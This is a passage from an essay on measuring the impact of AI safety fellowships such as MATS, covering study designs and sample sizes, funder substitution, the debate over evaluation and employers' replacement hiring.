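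MATS has one clear numerical cutoff, earlier in its process, but it is nearly useless for this purpose. In summer 2026, the 600 or so applicants with the best overall scores went on to the mentors. According to MATS, mentors ranked almost nobody from the bottom tenths of that group. Applicants just above the cutoff therefore had almost the same chance of becoming fellows as those just below it, so an evaluator would have no jump in that chance to study. Comparing the 120 or so people who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list is more promising, provided the evaluator excludes or accounts for anyone who later got a place.

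### How many people a study would need

Suppose that half of the applicants who narrowly miss a place on a programme end up in safety research, and that the programme raises this to 60% among the people it accepts. If a lottery decided who got in, a study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Regression discontinuity needs many more people, because acceptance and score are closely related and the analysis has to separate them. Development Impact's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a guide on a World Bank blog, gives the multiplier as:

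1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between acceptance and score. The multiplier is 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve around the line and 4 if they are evenly spread. Schochet (2008), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, similarly concluded that studies typically need samples three to four times larger.

Even these figures assume that the analysis includes everyone, however far from the cutoff, and that score and outcome are linearly related. Using only people close to the cutoff is safer but discards much of the data. Deke and Dragoset found in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* that the required sample is then between 9 and 17 times that of a randomised trial.

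| Method | People needed to detect a rise from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 780 |
| Regression discontinuity using all applicants | 2,150 to 3,120 |
| Regression discontinuity close to the line | 7,000 to 13,300 |

Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. All of them, together with an equal number of people who narrowly missed a place, would be enough for the second row of the table but not the third. Any single programme is far too small. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA takes about 30.

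Simply comparing accepted applicants with near-misses is less rigorous but much more feasible. With 120 people who received offers and 63 on a waiting list, this comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 22 points, so one MATS cohort would be enough to find a 30-point gain like the one in the invented example. Five cohorts of that size could detect a difference of about 10 points. Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programmes, and using this simpler comparison if there are still too few people. However, combined data would not show which programme was responsible for the result.

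Finding out where people came from takes more data than finding out whether the programme worked. If the percentages in the example came from 100 funded people and 100 near-misses, the 30-point gain would be clear, with a margin of error of plus or minus about 12 points. But the share of that gain that came from capabilities work could be anywhere from about 4% to 50%. A simple comparison would need about 435 people in each group to detect that a programme had halved the share of people in capabilities work from 10% to 5%.

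Applicants who narrowly miss and get in later make measurement even harder. In Jacob and Lefgren's data on NIH research grants, 96% of applicants on the winning side of the funding cutoff eventually received the grant, as did 24% of those on the losing side, usually after revising the same proposal. Being on the winning side therefore raised the chance of getting the grant by 72 percentage points instead of 100. A fellowship with the same pattern would need nearly twice as many people in its study as one where the cutoff fully determined who got in. This is a realistic concern for MATS because nearly half of the people its mentors ranked in 2026 had applied before.

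### When rejected applicants find other money

Some applicants who narrowly missed a grant are in safety research only because another funder paid for them. Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH research grant led to about one extra publication over five years, a period in which a typical unsuccessful applicant published 14. They suggested that many rejected researchers found money elsewhere. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were just as likely as those by successful applicants to list at least one funder. The comparison therefore measured the value of an NIH grant relative to the next best option, and could not show what would happen if all such funding disappeared.

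The same problem would affect a study of alignment grants. Suppose 20 of the 50 near-misses who work in safety research have grants from other safety funders and would have left the field without them. The first funder's comparison correctly shows that its decision changed the work of 30 people in every hundred, but safety funding as a whole kept 50 in the field. If two funders each funded everyone the other rejected, both could find that their grants made no difference, even if the field would collapse without them.

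A funder can also have a larger effect than its comparison suggests, for example when a MATS fellow leaves a place at Astra free for someone else. If the first funder had accepted those 20 people, and the other funder had used its money to bring in 20 from other fields, the first funder's grants would have added 50 people, not 30. Kline and Walters account for the same effect when competing preschools are full.

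An evaluator can address part of this problem by asking applicants who narrowly missed funding who pays them now. The evaluator could then separate those doing safety research on another grant from those doing it at an employer that would have hired them anyway. Funders would still have to compare their lists of applicants to learn who took the places that became free.

### The debate over whether to evaluate

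In reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and not only to place people who would otherwise never have arrived. Speed has value, but measuring it also requires a comparison group. Thomas-Walters pointed out that an evaluator can observe how long people take to get their first safety job. If fellows take eight months and near-miss applicants take fourteen, the programme saved about six months. This comparison is much more informative than a survey in which alumni estimate the time saved.

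Kidd was also reluctant to admit fellows by lottery, as one commenter had proposed. He expected human-level AI within a few years, so every cohort mattered, and the best mentors volunteered on the understanding that they could choose their fellows. A lottery might drive some of them away. This is a serious objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to looking up what past applicants did. Thomas-Walters replied that her proposal required no randomisation and would not force fellows on any mentor.

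Results also take time to appear. Kidd estimated that the most important ones, such as new organisations and senior appointments, take 6 to 18 months after the programme. That time has passed for earlier cohorts, but MATS did not review applications centrally until summer 2026, so an evaluator would have to work out from each mentor's decisions which earlier applicants were narrowly rejected. Scores from the central review are easier to use, but nobody can collect eighteen-month outcomes for those applicants until late 2027.

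Several people argued that a few exceptional fellows account for most of a programme's value. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, thought the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieved more than the other 12 together. Those three would usually be far above the acceptance line, so a comparison of applicants near the line would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are the most likely to reach safety research without help, so the programme may make less difference to them than to someone near the line.

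Neither side had data on this, but selectors may not recognise exceptional people in advance. Of the 60 junior researchers whom the senior researcher rated, the two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Some people who will become exceptional are therefore probably near the selection cutoff. Evidence from Head Start also suggests that people at the margin can gain the most, since Kline and Walters found larger effects on the test scores of children who were less likely to enrol.

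Thomas-Walters acknowledged that the result at the acceptance cutoff can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist. The same limit applies to measuring the source of funded effort. If the top applicants are mostly established safety researchers and the marginal ones mostly software engineers, an estimate based on near-misses would overstate the share of the whole cohort that came from outside safety research.

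Kidd also said Coefficient Giving had made several detailed but unpublished internal studies of MATS's impact. He thought the funder might do this better than an outside evaluator, because judging safety research takes expertise that is hard to hire. Other commenters replied that choosing good grants is a different skill from measuring what would have happened without them, and that nobody can check or learn from an unpublished study. Judging whether a project is valuable requires expertise, but recording whether someone works on safety, on capabilities or in another field requires much less. Kidd agreed that independent analysis by a capable team would be better still.

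A programme that studies its old data privately could publish the result only if it was flattering. Commenters suggested that the programme publish its definitions and method in advance, and have someone who doesn't know which applicants got in classify the outcomes. The programme would also need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their scores. For future cohorts, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

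Collecting the data costs little. Job histories and papers are often public, though a public profile may not show whether someone at an AI company works on safety or capabilities. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 to answer a survey. Paying 780 people that amount would cost $39,000, less than BlueDot's average Career Transition Grant. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and plans to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

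### What only employers know

Even a perfect comparison with near-misses would not test Thomas-Walters's second condition. If a fellow gets the last opening at a safety group and a near-miss comes second, the comparison shows one more safety researcher among the fellows and one fewer among the near-misses, even though the group would have filled the post either way.

Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, what they would have done if that person had not applied and who the other finalists were. If managers would have filled 60% of the posts behind the 30-point gain with someone equally good, only 12 points of the gain would count as growth. That figure would be too low if some of the unsuccessful candidates found other safety jobs, and following them would mean tracing a vacancy chain.

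The closest example she found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. That is useful evidence about the search, but the employers might still have found other good candidates. Records of how long posts stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail would help show where people are scarce. Żurek's review suggests that the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers, while the supply of junior researchers is growing fast. If so, junior posts are the most likely to have had an equally good runner-up.

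The university department or company that lost the researcher could report whether it refilled the post, how long that took and what work it dropped in the meantime. These answers would give a direct estimate of the replacement rate. AI companies may not want to discuss this with a safety funder, but the grantee's former colleagues would often know.
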